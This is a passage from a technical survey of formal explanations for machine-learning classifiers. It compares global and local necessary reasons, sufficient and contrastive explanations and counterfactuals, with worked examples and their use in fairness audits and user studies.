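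Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, found that errors also go in only one direction for sufficient reasons, provided that explanations need not be minimal. Every explanation valid on the full feature space is also valid on the sample, and enlarging the sample can only remove explanations. If explanations must be minimal, a larger sample can also add new ones. In one of their examples, the class depends on whether two yes/no features differ. If the sample contains only (0, 0) and (0, 1), "f2 = 0" looks sufficient for the class of (0, 0). Adding (1, 0) refutes it, and "f1 = 0 and f2 = 0", which was not minimal before, becomes the minimal explanation. A list of single core literals avoids this problem because a larger sample never adds a new entry.

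### Inputs that cannot occur

A sample leaves out real cases, while the full feature space includes cases that cannot occur. A reason that holds for every real member of a class fails if even one impossible member violates it.

Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, give a formal treatment. They write C for a set of constraints and F[C] for the set of instances that satisfy all of them. Their explanations are sufficient reasons for single decisions, but the definition of a global necessary reason needs only one change. A non-empty set E of literals is a reason for class c under the constraints when

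for every instance y in F[C], if E ⊈ y, then M(y) ≠ c.

One of their examples has two features, gender (male or female) and pregnancy (yes or no), and assumes that only women can be pregnant. The classifier assigns class 1 to anyone who is female or pregnant. Over the full feature space, class 1 has three members: a pregnant woman, a woman who is not pregnant, and a pregnant man. No literal is common to all three. The constraint rules out the pregnant man, leaving only women in class 1, so "female" becomes a global necessary reason for that class.

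Constraints can also allow exceptions to the earlier result that both classes of a two-class classifier have a core literal only if the model uses a single yes/no feature. Suppose a clinic's model offers a test to women who are pregnant or have a certain risk factor, and to nobody else. "Female" is then core to an offer. In the full feature space, a refusal has no core literal, because the model would refuse a pregnant man. If a constraint excludes pregnant men, every patient the model refuses is not pregnant, so "not pregnant" is core to a refusal. Both classes then have a core literal, although the model uses three features. The earlier proof no longer applies because it relied on an instance that lacks both literals, which in this example is the excluded pregnant man.

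Some of the literals gained in this way are by-products of the constraint. For example, suppose a model reads only the pregnancy feature and assigns class A to pregnant patients. Under the same constraint, "pregnant" and "female" are both core to class A, even though the model ignores gender. Cooper and Amgoud call the corresponding sufficient reasons superfluous and remove them by keeping only the explanations with the widest *coverage*, the set of possible instances that contain an explanation. Necessary reasons would need the opposite preference. "Pregnant" has narrower coverage than "female" and implies it, so "pregnant" alone is the whole requirement.

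Such a filter matters more for sufficient reasons. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that reads only its last feature, under a constraint that makes this feature 1 exactly when at least half of the other features are 1. With 21 features, an input of all 1s has 184,757 minimal sufficient reasons, and their method keeps only one. A class has at most one core literal for each feature, so it could have no more than 21 here.

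Cooper and Amgoud also point out that explaining from a dataset is mathematically the same as imposing an artificial constraint that allows only the inputs in the dataset. Applied to necessary reasons, this puts all three lists of core literals in order. If the sample contains at least one member of the class and only possible inputs, then

core over the full space ⊆ core over possible inputs ⊆ core over the sample.

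In the "female or pregnant" example, a sample containing only a pregnant woman gives the list {female, pregnant}. The list for possible inputs is {female}, and the list for the full space is empty. Any literal on the full-space list is certain to hold for real cases, and any literal missing from the sample's list can be ruled out as a requirement. Only literals on the sample's list but not on the full-space list need further checking. This ordering of the lists can fail when a tool generates the sample by altering inputs at random, since some of the altered inputs may be impossible.

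A solver can treat the constraints as extra conditions in the formula. The quick calculation for perceptrons no longer works in general, because the best value for one feature may be incompatible with the best value for another. The guarantee also becomes narrower, because it covers only possible inputs. The model will still classify an impossible one, such as a record that wrongly lists a man as pregnant.

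### Near-necessary conditions

Denial by the college has no core literal, but eight of the nine denied applicants failed the exam. A strict definition discards this information. A graded measure can keep it by giving the share of class members that satisfy a condition φ:

P(x satisfies φ | M(x) = c).

With all sixteen applicants equally likely, the share is 8/9 for "failed exam" and 5/9 for each of "first-time applicant", "no work experience" and "poor grades". If every instance has a positive probability, the share equals 1 exactly when φ is necessary.

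Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, call this share the probability of necessity and liken it to recall, the proportion of positive cases that a test detects. Their probability of sufficiency is the share of instances satisfying φ that belong to the class. Both depend on a chosen distribution, and they are global measures only if that distribution describes a whole population rather than the neighbourhood of one input.

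The LENS algorithm finds minimal conditions whose probability of sufficiency reaches a threshold, then reports the share of the outcome that they cover together. In the mountain example, "mild and climbing" and "freezing and skiing" each cover half of the class and together cover all of it. The combined score therefore measures the coverage of conditions joined by "or", as in the earlier exact descriptions of a class. Raising the threshold leaves fewer conditions and can lower their joint coverage.

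If two literals are each strictly necessary for a class, they are also necessary together. Graded necessity lacks this property, since two literals that each hold for 90% of a class may hold together for only 80%. Among denied applicants, "failed exam" scores 8/9 and "first-time applicant" scores 5/9, but the pair scores 4/9. Adding literals never raises the score, and the empty condition always scores 1, so a search for the highest score would return nothing useful.

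A share may also be high because the value is common among all inputs. If 95% of all inputs have a value that the model ignores, about 95% of each class will usually have it too. The share is therefore more informative when compared with the rate for all inputs, which is 50% for "failed exam". Sampling error also has a different effect here, because it can make an estimated share too low as well as too high.

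A second way to grade necessity is to measure the proportion of instances violating φ that are outside the class. "Every member of the class satisfies φ" is logically equivalent to "every instance that violates φ is outside the class", but Watson and colleagues note that the corresponding probabilities can differ. Suppose 900 of a bank's 1,000 loan applicants already have an account there, and a model approves 895 of them and 95 of the other 100. About 90% of approved applicants have an account, so an account looks nearly necessary, but only 5% of applicants without one are rejected.

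A rare class has the opposite effect. If a model selects 10 of 1,000 taxpayers for an audit, and five of the ten are among the 500 who are self-employed, then only 50% of those selected are self-employed. But 99% of the taxpayers who are not self-employed avoid an audit, because audits are rare. Someone who wants to avoid a class by lacking a value needs this second probability, not the share of the class's members who have the value.

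### Causal necessity

Watson and colleagues also discuss a measure from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Given that a possible cause and an outcome both occurred, it is the probability that the outcome would have been different without the cause. In their example, Alice took an aspirin and has no headache, and the measure is the probability that she would have one if she had not taken it.

To apply this to a classifier, we take the members of a class that contain a literal, change that feature and see whether the class changes. "Mild" scores 1 for the mountain, because x2, the only mild member, leaves the class at any other temperature. The freezing member, x4, does not affect this score because we test only members that contain the literal. Every core literal scores 1, but a literal can also score 1 without being core, as "mild" does.

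In a model of the real world, changing one feature may also change others, as when further education raises someone's income. Whether a feature value is necessary then depends on causal assumptions that the classifier does not contain. Galhotra and colleagues argued in 2021 that non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency are misleading. Watson and colleagues reject this and treat the logical, probabilistic and causal versions as answers to different questions.

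### Scores for sets of features

The most recent formal results, in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), concern a different quantity, the global probabilistic *contrastive reason*. This is a set of features S whose score reaches a chosen threshold. The score is the probability that an input's class changes when we randomly redraw its features in S and keep the others fixed, averaged over all inputs.

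In the outing example, with all nine instances equally likely, the contrastive score is 16/27 for temperature and 8/27 for activity. These scores add no information to Koriche and Bounia's, because for this distribution the contrastive score of a set is one minus their score for the remaining features.

The table compares the measures for a literal that is core to its class and for one that is not.

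| Quantity | "Hot" for the beach | "Mild" for the mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class that has the value | 1 | 1/2 |
| Share of instances without the value that are outside the class | 1 | 5/6 |
| Share of class members with the value that leave the class when it changes | 1 | 1 |
| Contrastive score of temperature | 16/27 | 16/27 |

Only the first two rows give graded forms of a global necessary reason. The contrastive score is the same in both columns because it refers to neither a value nor a class.

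The score can even be higher for a classifier with no necessary feature values than for one with many. Suppose a model with ten yes/no features assigns class 1 only when all ten are 1. Each of the ten values is necessary for class 1, but each feature scores 1/1,024, because redrawing it rarely changes the class. If the model instead classifies by whether an even number of features are 1, every feature scores 1/2, the highest possible score for one evenly distributed yes/no feature, even though neither class has a core literal.

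A threshold of 1 recovers the strict definition of sufficient reasons. Bassan and colleagues write that it does the same for contrastive reasons, but over a finite feature space no contrastive reason can score 1, because redrawing the features in S can return their original values. The strict definition of a contrastive reason requires only that some change to S alters the class.

Their main results are about computation. They prove that the global scores never fall when a feature is added to the set, whereas the scores for single decisions can. For x9, a mild day with a friend who likes skiing, fixing only the activity lowers the probability of the cinema from 4/9 to 1/3. Averaged over all nine outings, though, fixing the activity raises the sufficiency score from 29/81 to 33/81.

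A greedy method can therefore start with all features and remove one at a time while the score stays above the threshold. When no single feature can be removed, no larger group can be either, so the set is minimal. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that is quick to run. The corresponding problem for single decisions is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. The global method is fast because it only counts over the dataset, so its guarantee holds only for that dataset's distribution.

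## How explanations of single decisions differ

A global necessary reason cannot explain why the classifier chose the mountain for x2 (mild, climbing), because the mountain class requires no particular value. In the outing table, only the three beach decisions have such a reason. Explanations of single decisions are based on what would happen if parts of one instance changed. Several of them also use the word "necessary", but they support different conclusions.

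### Necessary for one decision

The local necessary reason that Amgoud and Cooper define, under the name "sceptical necessary reason", is a set E of literals from an instance x such that

E ⊆ x, and for every instance y that differs from x in exactly the features of E, M(y) ≠ M(x).

Every value in E must change to a different value in its domain, while the rest of x stays the same. E can't be empty, because changing no values gives x again. The table shows which classes result from changing each part of the first three instances.

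| Instance and class | Change temperature only | Change activity only | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (hot, climbing), beach | mountain or cinema | beach | mountain or cinema |
| x2 (mild, climbing), mountain | beach or cinema | cinema | beach, cinema or mountain |
| x3 (freezing, reading), cinema | beach or cinema | mountain or cinema | beach, mountain or cinema |

A change gives a local necessary reason when the instance's own class is missing from the cell. x1 has two such reasons, {hot} and {hot, climbing}, and x2 has {mild} and {climbing}. x3 has none, because every kind of change can leave it in the cinema class. x8 is the only other instance without one. Seven of the nine decisions therefore have a local necessary reason, and three have a global one.

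The last cell for x2 contains "mountain" because of x4 (freezing, skiing). Mild weather and climbing are each necessary for x2's class, but changing both can result in "mountain" again. A local necessary reason does not guarantee that larger changes will also change the class.

Conversely, two values can be necessary together but not separately. Greg passed the entrance exam, has applied before and has work experience, but has poor grades. The college would still admit him if he were a first-time applicant, or if he had no work experience. It would reject him if both were true, but admit him if his grades were also good. So {earlier application, work experience} is a local necessary reason for Greg's admission, but neither value is one on its own, nor is the set that also includes his grades. Global necessary reasons are simpler because their non-empty parts and their unions are always global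 necessary reasons too.

With yes/no features, every decision has at least one local necessary reason. Take an instance x and any instance y outside its class, and let E be the literals of x that y lacks. Each feature has only one other value, so y is the only instance that differs from x in exactly those features, which makes E a local necessary reason. Each instance outside the class gives one such reason. Greg has nine because the college denies nine of the sixteen possible applicants. Amgoud and Cooper note that a decision may have no local necessary reason, which can happen only when some feature has three or more values.

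### From one decision to a whole class

Every global necessary reason is also a local one for each member of the class. If E is a global necessary reason for class c, then every member x of c contains E. Any instance that differs from x in exactly the features of E lacks the literals in E, so it lies outside c.

Conversely, suppose E is a local necessary reason for every member of c. Then every member contains E, so E is a non-empty set of core literals and therefore a global necessary reason. A single literal is thus core exactly when it is a local necessary reason for every member of c.

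The global necessary reasons for a class are the local ones that all its members share. For the beach, x1, x6 and x7 share only {hot}. For the mountain, x2 has {mild} and {climbing} while x4 has {freezing} and {skiing}, so they share none. For the cinema, x3 has no local necessary reason, so the class has no global one.

It is not enough to check the members that contain the literal, because "mild" would pass that test for the mountain.

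A value that is necessary for one decision may be far from a requirement for the class. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, describe a different admission classifier, with a fifth feature for whether the applicant comes from a rich hometown. It admits an applicant who meets all of these conditions:

- passed the exam or has good grades
- passed the exam or comes from a rich hometown
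- passed the exam or has work experience
- is a first-time applicant or comes from a rich hometown
- has applied before, has good grades or has work experience

Luna passed the exam, has applied before, has good grades and work experience, and comes from a rich hometown. The classifier admits her, but without the rich hometown she would fail the fourth condition. Her hometown is therefore necessary for this decision.

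A rich hometown is not necessary for admission, because the classifier also admits a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has good grades, but has no experience and no rich hometown. Admit has no core literal, meaning that no single feature value is shared by every admitted applicant. The classifier admits a repeat applicant who failed the exam but has good grades, experience and a rich hometown. These two applicants share only their good grades, and an applicant with poor grades can be admitted if they passed the exam and have experience and a rich hometown. Luna's explanation would therefore be wrong as a general rule, while a list of global necessary reasons would be empty and would not show that her admission depends on her hometown.

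That a feature value is necessary for one decision shows only that the classifier uses the feature. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove for yes/no features and two classes that every feature is either necessary for at least one decision or redundant for all of them. If changing a feature by itself never altered the class, the classifier would ignore that feature.

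### Nearest counterfactuals

Most counterfactual explanation tools list values to acquire, such as an income of $35,000, instead of values to give up. Amgoud and Cooper call these explanations *credulous sufficient reasons*. To find one for x, we take any instance y in another class and list the literals of y that x lacks. At least one always exists, because every instance outside x's class gives such a list.

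x3 has five counterfactuals: {hot}, {skiing}, {hot, climbing}, {hot, skiing} and {mild, climbing}. A tool usually reports only the nearest, the one that changes the fewest features or is closest on some distance measure. If we count changed features, x3 has two nearest counterfactuals, "hot" and "skiing", and x2 has four: "hot", "freezing", "reading" and "skiing". Amgoud and Cooper's worked example omits "skiing" for x3 and both "freezing" and "skiing" for x2, although all three changes satisfy their definition.

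Reporting only the nearest counterfactual can leave out alternatives. If mild counts as closer to hot than freezing does, the nearest counterfactual for x1 is "mild". That counterfactual is correct, but a freezing day would also rule out the beach. The local necessary reason {hot} covers both changes, and together with {hot, climbing} it covers all six counterfactuals for x1.

A counterfactual has the advantage of leading to a known class. Someone at x3 who wants to go to the mountain can learn from it that having a friend who likes skiing would be enough. A necessary reason identifies only how to leave a class, not which class comes next.

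The guarantee holds only while the other features stay the same. Changing the activity to skiing changes the class of x3 from cinema to mountain, but if the weather also changes to mild, the result is x9, whose class is cinema. A global necessary reason has no such restriction. If the day is not hot, the class cannot be beach, whatever the activity.

There may also be no counterfactual if the tool limits the changes it accepts. Some tools exclude changes to features the user can't control, such as age, and some accept only instances within a fixed distance of the original. If the friend at x3 will only ever read and hot weather is impossible, no acceptable change alters the decision to go to the cinema.

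Amgoud and Cooper's comparison lists Sceptical Validity among the properties of explanations made of new values, but these explanations satisfy it only vacuously. The axiom concerns instances that differ from x in exactly the literals of the explanation, and an explanation made of new values contains no literals of x, so there are no such instances. Despite the word "sceptical", the axiom therefore does not ensure that the class changes whatever new values the user picks. It gives a real guarantee only together with Feasibility, which requires the explanation to be part of x. An explainer satisfies both axioms exactly when everything it returns is a local necessary reason.

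### Contrastive explanations

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines a *contrastive explanation* as a minimal set of an instance's feature values that can be changed to alter its class while the other values stay fixed. For a local necessary reason, every way of changing all its values must alter the class, rather than at least one.

x3 has two contrastive explanations but no local necessary reason. Temperature is a contrastive explanation because a hot day leads to the beach, and activity is one because skiing leads to the mountain. Neither is a local necessary reason, because a mild day or a friend who likes climbing would leave the class unchanged. The same difference appears in the medical example of Ji and Darwiche, where only some ways of changing both weight and blood type reverse the decision.

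When all features are yes/no, every contrastive explanation is also a local necessary reason. A contrastive explanation is minimal, so changing the class through its features alone requires changing all of them, and there is only one way to do that. All four features in the 2020 paper's running example have two values, so the example doesn't show the difference between the two kinds of explanation.

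These explanations are also local necessary reasons when they contain a core literal. Amgoud and Cooper give the condition as "when core literals exist", but the existence of core literals in the class is not enough. Suppose we altered the outing classifier so that a hot day with a friend who likes skiing led to the cinema. The beach would still require a hot day. For x1, activity would be a contrastive explanation because changing climbing to skiing would lead to the cinema, but it would not be a local necessary reason because changing climbing to reading would still lead to the beach.

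They also consider a contrastive explanation useless to a person when it guarantees only that some unspecified change would alter the class. This seems too harsh, because the explanation still identifies which features could make a difference. A solver that finds such a set of features also finds new values for them that change the class. A tool can report those values along with the set, which turns the explanation into an ordinary counterfactual.

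*Local sufficient reasons* are minimal parts of an instance that guarantee its class. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that they are exactly the minimal sets that share a literal with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. If a sufficient reason and a contrastive explanation shared no literal, we could change the class while keeping the sufficient reason intact, which is impossible because the sufficient reason guarantees the class. The duality between counterexamples and absolute explanations is a separate result about whole classes.

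The example in the 2020 paper shows how useful this link is. A classifier predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts "skip" for long items. For short ones it predicts "read" if the thread is new or the author is known, and "skip" otherwise. Consider a short item in a new thread by a known author, which the user reads at work. There are two contrastive explanations:

- {short}, because the user would skip a long item
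- {new thread, known author}, because the user would skip a short follow-up by an unknown author

The local sufficient reasons must share a literal with both, so they are {short, new thread} and {short, known author}. The paper gives only the first and concludes from the decision tree that there are no others. The second is easy to miss because the path for this item never tests the author, but a short item by a known author gets the same class whether or not the thread is new.

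The class "read" has one core literal, "short". The other contrastive explanation does not apply to the whole class, because the user also reads short follow-ups by known authors and short items in new threads by unknown authors.

### Values in every sufficient reason

Darwiche and Hirth call a value necessary for a decision if every local sufficient reason for that decision contains it. They call the set of all such values the *necessary property*. Greg's decision has two local sufficient reasons, {passed exam, earlier application} and {passed exam, work experience}, so its necessary property is {passed exam}.

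Darwiche and Hirth use the term *necessary reason* only when the necessary property is itself the only sufficient reason. Susan, a first-time applicant without experience, has a single sufficient reason, {passed exam, good grades}, so this is also the necessary reason for her admission. They therefore allow the statement that the college admitted Susan *because* she passed the exam and has good grades. Greg has no necessary reason, so they allow no such statement for him.

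Amgoud and Cooper use "necessary reason" for the intersection of the sufficient reasons, which Darwiche and Hirth call the necessary property. They object that removing this intersection may not change the decision. The objection is correct if removing the intersection means changing every value in it. For example, suppose a classifier tests whether two yes/no features are equal. At (1, 1), the only sufficient reason contains both values, but changing both gives (0, 0), which has the same class.

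Darwiche and Hirth prove that with yes/no features, changing only one necessary value of an instance always changes the decision. If the decision stayed the same, the instance's other values would guarantee the class by themselves. Some sufficient reason would then lack the changed value, so that value would not be necessary.

Darwiche and Hirth illustrate the limit of this guarantee with a classifier that assigns the positive class when Z = 1 and X = Y. If all three features are 1, all three values are necessary for the decision. Changing X or Y alone makes the result negative, but changing both makes it positive again, so only "Z = 1" is core to the positive class. The new decision has the sufficient reason {X = 0, Y = 0, Z = 1}, and the two decisions have no sufficient reason in common.

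The guarantee also depends on each feature having only two values. The only sufficient reason for x5 (freezing, climbing) is the whole instance, so climbing belongs to the necessary property. But changing climbing to reading gives x3, which is still classified as a cinema outing. Darwiche and Hirth consider only yes/no features, so this does not contradict their result.

For such features, the necessary property consists of exactly the values that are local necessary reasons by themselves. It therefore leaves out reasons that combine several values, such as Greg's earlier application and work experience.

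Intersecting the sufficient reasons of all members of a class, instead of those of one instance, gives the core literals, which every member shares. Every sufficient reason must contain every core literal, since otherwise changing the missing one would take the instance out of the class while the reason still held. Conversely, a literal in every sufficient reason of every member must occur in every member. In the admission example, Greg's {passed exam} and Susan's {passed exam, good grades} already have only the passed exam in common.

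In 2022, Darwiche and Ji used "necessary reason" to mean a contrastive explanation instead. Greg, who had no necessary reason under the 2020 definition, has two under the later one: {passed exam} and {earlier application, work experience}. The term's meaning in this literature therefore depends on which definition a paper uses.

### Features that matter to every decision

In 2024, Bassan and colleagues extended the idea of a necessary feature from one decision to all of a classifier's decisions, for classifiers with yes/no features and two classes. They call a feature *globally necessary* if it belongs to every sufficient reason for every instance. They show that a feature is necessary for a decision exactly when changing it alone alters that decision. A feature is therefore globally necessary exactly when changing it alone alters the class of every instance.

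This definition refers only to a feature, while a global necessary reason also refers to a value and a class. Either notion can apply without the other.

In the admission example, a pass is core to Admit, but the exam is not globally necessary in the 2024 sense, because the college rejects some applicants whether they pass or fail.

Three-bit parity is the opposite case. The classifier has three yes/no features and assigns "odd" or "even" according to how many of them are 1:

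| Class | Instances |
|---|---|
| Odd | 100, 010, 001, 111 |
| Even | 000, 110, 101, 011 |

Changing any one feature of any instance moves the instance to the other class, so all three features are globally necessary in the 2024 sense. But each feature takes both values within each class, so neither class has a core literal. For example, the first feature's value of 1 is necessary for "odd" at 111, but its value of 0 is necessary for "odd" at 001.

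Parity also shows that local necessity can alternate as more features change. Starting from 111, changing one feature gives "even", changing two gives "odd" again, and changing all three gives "even".

The two global notions almost exclude each other. If a feature is globally necessary in the 2024 sense, changing it pairs every instance with one in the other class, so each class contains exactly half of all instances. A class with a core literal lies within the half of the feature space that has that literal. If both conditions hold, the class must fill that half, so the classifier's output depends only on that literal's feature.

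Of the 254 two-class classifiers on three yes/no features, 38 have a globally necessary feature in the 2024 sense. Only six of those 38 also have a core literal for some class, and each of the six depends on a single feature.

A related notion does apply to features with more values. In their 2026 paper, Bassan and colleagues define a *global contrastive reason* as a set of features such that, for every instance, changing only features in that set can alter the class. Temperature qualifies in the outing example, because changing it to mild alters the class of any beach outing and changing it to hot alters the class of any other outing. Activity does not qualify, because changing it never alters the class of a beach outing. Changing the temperature can alter all nine decisions, although beach is the only class that requires a particular temperature.

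### The notions side by side

The table compares what each explanation lets a user conclude. "Always exists" means that the explanation exists for every decision or, in the two global rows, for every class or classifier.

| Explanation | What stays fixed | What varies | Always exists? | What the user may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Nothing | The whole instance | No | Any instance that lacks one of these values is outside the class. |
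| Local necessary reason | The instance's other values | All the listed values, in every possible way | Only with yes/no features | Changing all these values, and nothing else, always changes the class. |
| Nearest counterfactual | The instance's other values | The listed features, which take the stated new values | Yes, unless the tool restricts the changes | This particular change alters the class. |
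| Contrastive explanation | The instance's other values | The listed features | Yes | At least one change to these features alters the class. |
| Necessary property (Darwiche and Hirth) | The instance's other values | One listed value at a time | No, it may be empty | With yes/no features, changing any one of these values alone changes the class. |
| Globally necessary feature (Bassan and colleagues, 2024) | The other features of each instance | The feature, for every instance in turn | No | Changing this feature alone changes the class of every instance. |

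## What a global necessary reason tells a user or an auditor

Calautti and colleagues propose using global necessary reasons to find out what a class requires, to find a sure way to avoid a class, and to expose bias in a classifier. The second use has the firmest guarantee, while the third can reveal bias but cannot rule it out.

### Reaching a class

A global necessary reason lists the requirements that a person must meet to be assigned the class they want. An applicant who failed the college's entrance exam can see from it that better grades won't help unless they pass the exam. Meeting the requirements may still not be enough, since the college rejects one applicant who passed. Someone who wants a guarantee needs a global sufficient reason instead.

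Some requirements are also beyond a person's control. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) describes how models can give people fixed predictions, meaning that no action available to them would get them the outcome they want. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) extends this idea to groups and calls a region of the feature space "confined" if everyone in it has a fixed prediction. A core literal for an unchangeable feature always creates a confined region. For example, if a lender approves only people born in the country, everyone born abroad is in a confined region.

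A region can be confined even if no core literal mentions the unchangeable features, so an auditor who checks only the core literals can miss people who have no way to get approved. In the loan example with three approved applicants, suppose people can change their employment and income but not their debt or credit history. No core literal mentions debt or credit history, but {existing debt, poor credit history} is a counterexample to approval, so nobody with both can get a loan. In general, if people can change some features freely and others not at all, a person cannot overturn a refusal exactly when their unchangeable values include a counterexample to approval.

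Real people face limits that these checks can miss, such as how much they can earn. *Prediction without Preclusion* therefore recommends using the checks to flag models that shut people out, but not to certify models as safe. It also points out that people who can't overturn a refusal never get a loan, so they can't produce the repayment data that would show they are creditworthy.

### Avoiding a class

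A person can avoid a class by breaking any one of its requirements, whatever else changes. The lender that rejects only people with both a low income and a past default will approve anyone who raises their income out of the low band, even if they have a past default that they can't undo. With three or more classes, avoiding one may not lead to the class the person wants. To reach a class, a person must meet every requirement, so an unmet requirement that they can't change will block them.

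Many unwanted classes have no global necessary reason, because a model can often reject someone on any of several grounds. If a lender rejects some people only for low income and others only for a past default, neither is necessary for rejection. A person may then need to fix more than one problem to be accepted.

The guarantee can also help the people the model is meant to catch. If a fraud detector flags a payment only when it goes abroad, publishing that requirement lets fraudsters know that domestic payments will never trigger a flag.

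### What an audit can prove

If "male" is core to loan approval over the whole feature space, the classifier rejects every applicant who is not male, however strong the rest of the application. This also proves that the classifier uses gender, because changing only that feature turns any approval into a rejection.

An auditor should check both classes. Suppose a lender rejects women with low incomes and approves everyone else. Approval has no core literal, because the approved applicants include both men and women, and both high and low incomes. But "female" and "low income" are both core to rejection, which shows that the lender never rejects a man.

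A classifier can be unfair even if a protected feature is absent from both lists. Suppose a lender gives one point each for being male, having a stable job, having a high income and having a good credit history, and approves anyone with at least three points. Men need at least two of the other three advantages, while women need all three. The lender therefore approves four of the eight possible profiles for men and one of the eight for women. Changing only the applicant's sex would reverse six of the sixteen decisions.

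Neither class has a core literal. "Male" is not one for approval because the lender approves one woman. Rejection has none because the lender rejects both a man whose only other advantage is a stable job and a woman who lacks only a stable job, and these two applicants have no feature value in common.

In a real case with the same structure, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2023) alleged that the tutoring company iTutorGroup programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The table applies this rule to three age bands.

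| Sex | Under 55 | 55–59 | 60 or older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | not rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Men | not rejected | not rejected | rejected |

The rule uses only sex and age, but each class includes both sexes and two age bands, so neither class has a core literal. Conditions that allow several values for one feature reveal part of the problem, by showing that everyone who avoids rejection is under 60. The different treatment of women appears only in a condition that combines both features: anyone who avoids rejection is male or is not aged 55 to 59.

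According to the news site K-12 Dive, the agency's complaint described an applicant whom the software rejected immediately. She reapplied about a day later with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical information, and the company offered her an interview. Changing one feature of one application exposed a rule that would not have appeared in a list of core literals. The company denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the case.

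An auditor with access to the model can use a solver to run the same test on every possible application. The solver searches for two applications that differ only in the protected feature and get different classes. If no such pair exists, the protected feature never affects the class.

A complete list of counterexamples gives the same answer, because membership of a class depends on a feature exactly when some counterexample to the class includes that feature. If none does, changing the feature can't create or remove a counterexample, so it can't affect membership. Conversely, suppose a counterexample contains the literal "f = v". Because counterexamples are minimal, some instance of the class contains all the counterexample's other literals. Changing that instance's value of f to v completes the counterexample, so the instance leaves the class. In the points example, approval depends on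 sex because three counterexamples to approval include it, one of which is {female, no stable job}.

### Proxy features

A proxy is a feature that carries information about another feature. For example, a person's college can indicate their gender. Suppose a lender's model has no gender feature but approves only graduates of men's colleges. If these colleges admit only men, the model rejects every woman. The core literal for approval is "attended a men's college", so an auditor who looks only for "male" will miss the exclusion.

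Adding gender to the model's inputs may not help. If the model ignores gender, "male" becomes core to approval only when the auditor excludes impossible inputs, such as a woman who attended a men's college. So an auditor who wants to find exclusions in the real population needs to know how the features are related.

People can also overlook a proxy when an explanation shows it to them. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) analysed responses from 350 people who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. Each participant saw predictions from a model biased against women, either directly through gender or indirectly through attendance at a women's college. Some also saw how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

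These explanations helped participants notice the direct bias but not the indirect one. In both cases, participants who saw explanations accepted fewer women. When participants with explanations also learned about the model's bias and the risk of proxies, they were better at recognizing the indirect bias and accepted more women. The explanations concerned single predictions, so we don't know whether the results apply to global necessary reasons. Still, the results suggest that an audit report should state what a proxy stands for.

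### The classifier and the world

Global necessary reasons describe the function a classifier computes, not causes in the world. Suppose a model labels patients as infected only if they have a fever. A patient who takes a drug that stops the fever will avoid the label but may still be infected. If a model predicts loan repayment only for people with stable jobs, getting a stable job may not make someone more likely to repay.

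Changing one feature to act on a reason can also change others that are causally linked to it. If a college requires both work experience and good grades, an applicant who takes a job to meet the first requirement may have less time to study and fail the second. The guarantee for avoiding a class is safer because it holds whatever happens to the other features. Both guarantees apply only to the current model, and retraining can change the requirements.

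A core literal proves to an auditor that the classifier excludes a group, but it doesn't show why. The exclusion could come from a deliberate rule or from patterns in the training data. If staff can override the classifier, the organisation may not impose the same requirement.

Amgoud and Cooper list causality, actionability and fairness among the additional properties that can help select reasonable explanations. The definition of a global necessary reason includes none of them.

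### Are necessary reasons easier for people?

Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons suit people better than sufficient ones because they are shorter, fewer in number and cover every alternative value at once. For global reasons, much of this follows from the definitions. A core literal rules out every other value of its feature. For example, if the class "beach" requires "hot", no other value of that feature can lead to the beach. This is no advantage with yes/no features, because each value has only one alternative.

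We can prove that global necessary reasons never outnumber global sufficient reasons against the same class, whereas Amgoud and Cooper write that necessary reasons are "typically" fewer. If we replace each literal in a global necessary reason with another value of the same feature, every instance that contains the new set lacks a core literal, so the new set excludes the class. If we always use the same replacement for a given literal, different necessary reasons produce different sets, so there are at least as many sufficient reasons as necessary ones.

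Minimal global necessary reasons have one literal each, the shortest possible length. But they are short and few partly because they contain less information. The single core literal for loan approval, for example, describes the class much less precisely than the five counterexamples do.

Whether people understand necessary reasons better, or make better decisions with them, is an empirical question. Amgoud and Cooper rely on earlier research and don't report a user test of their own. They conclude cautiously that necessary reasons "seem more compatible with human preferences".

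### Evidence from user studies

They cite *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually* (Warren, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), a study of counterfactuals that explain several instances. An earlier preprint, *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023), describes an experiment in which 207 people predicted whether a model would classify someone as earning more than $50,000 a year. Participants first worked through 40 cases with explanations, then 40 new ones without.

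One group of participants saw a separate counterfactual for each case, with its own target values. A second group saw the same target values, such as a bachelor's degree and 50 working hours a week, for five similar people. A third group saw the shared values and a hint that the person belonged to a group of similar people. Accuracy on the new cases was 81.6% for the first group, 83.9% for the second and 83.2% for the third.

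The type of explanation had no significant overall effect on accuracy (p = .840). Warren and colleagues found a significant trend (p = .013) in the order they expected, which placed the hint group highest, but that group's average was slightly below that of the group without the hint. Participants were already about 80% accurate in the first phase, which left little room for improvement. Every explanation changed exactly two features, so the experiment did not test whether shorter explanations work better.

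Two other studies come closer to testing whether covering many values at once helps. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, gave 252 people explanations of rejected loan applications. Some explanations gave exact values that would lead to approval, while others gave ranges that guaranteed it. Participants who saw ranges scored 9.24 out of 12 on questions about the model, and those who saw exact values scored 5.46.

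This is a large difference, but the ranges also contained more information. For some questions, participants had to say whether a changed application would succeed, and they could often work this out by checking whether its values fell within the ranges. The ranges were local *sufficient* explanations, because they described what was enough for one applicant.

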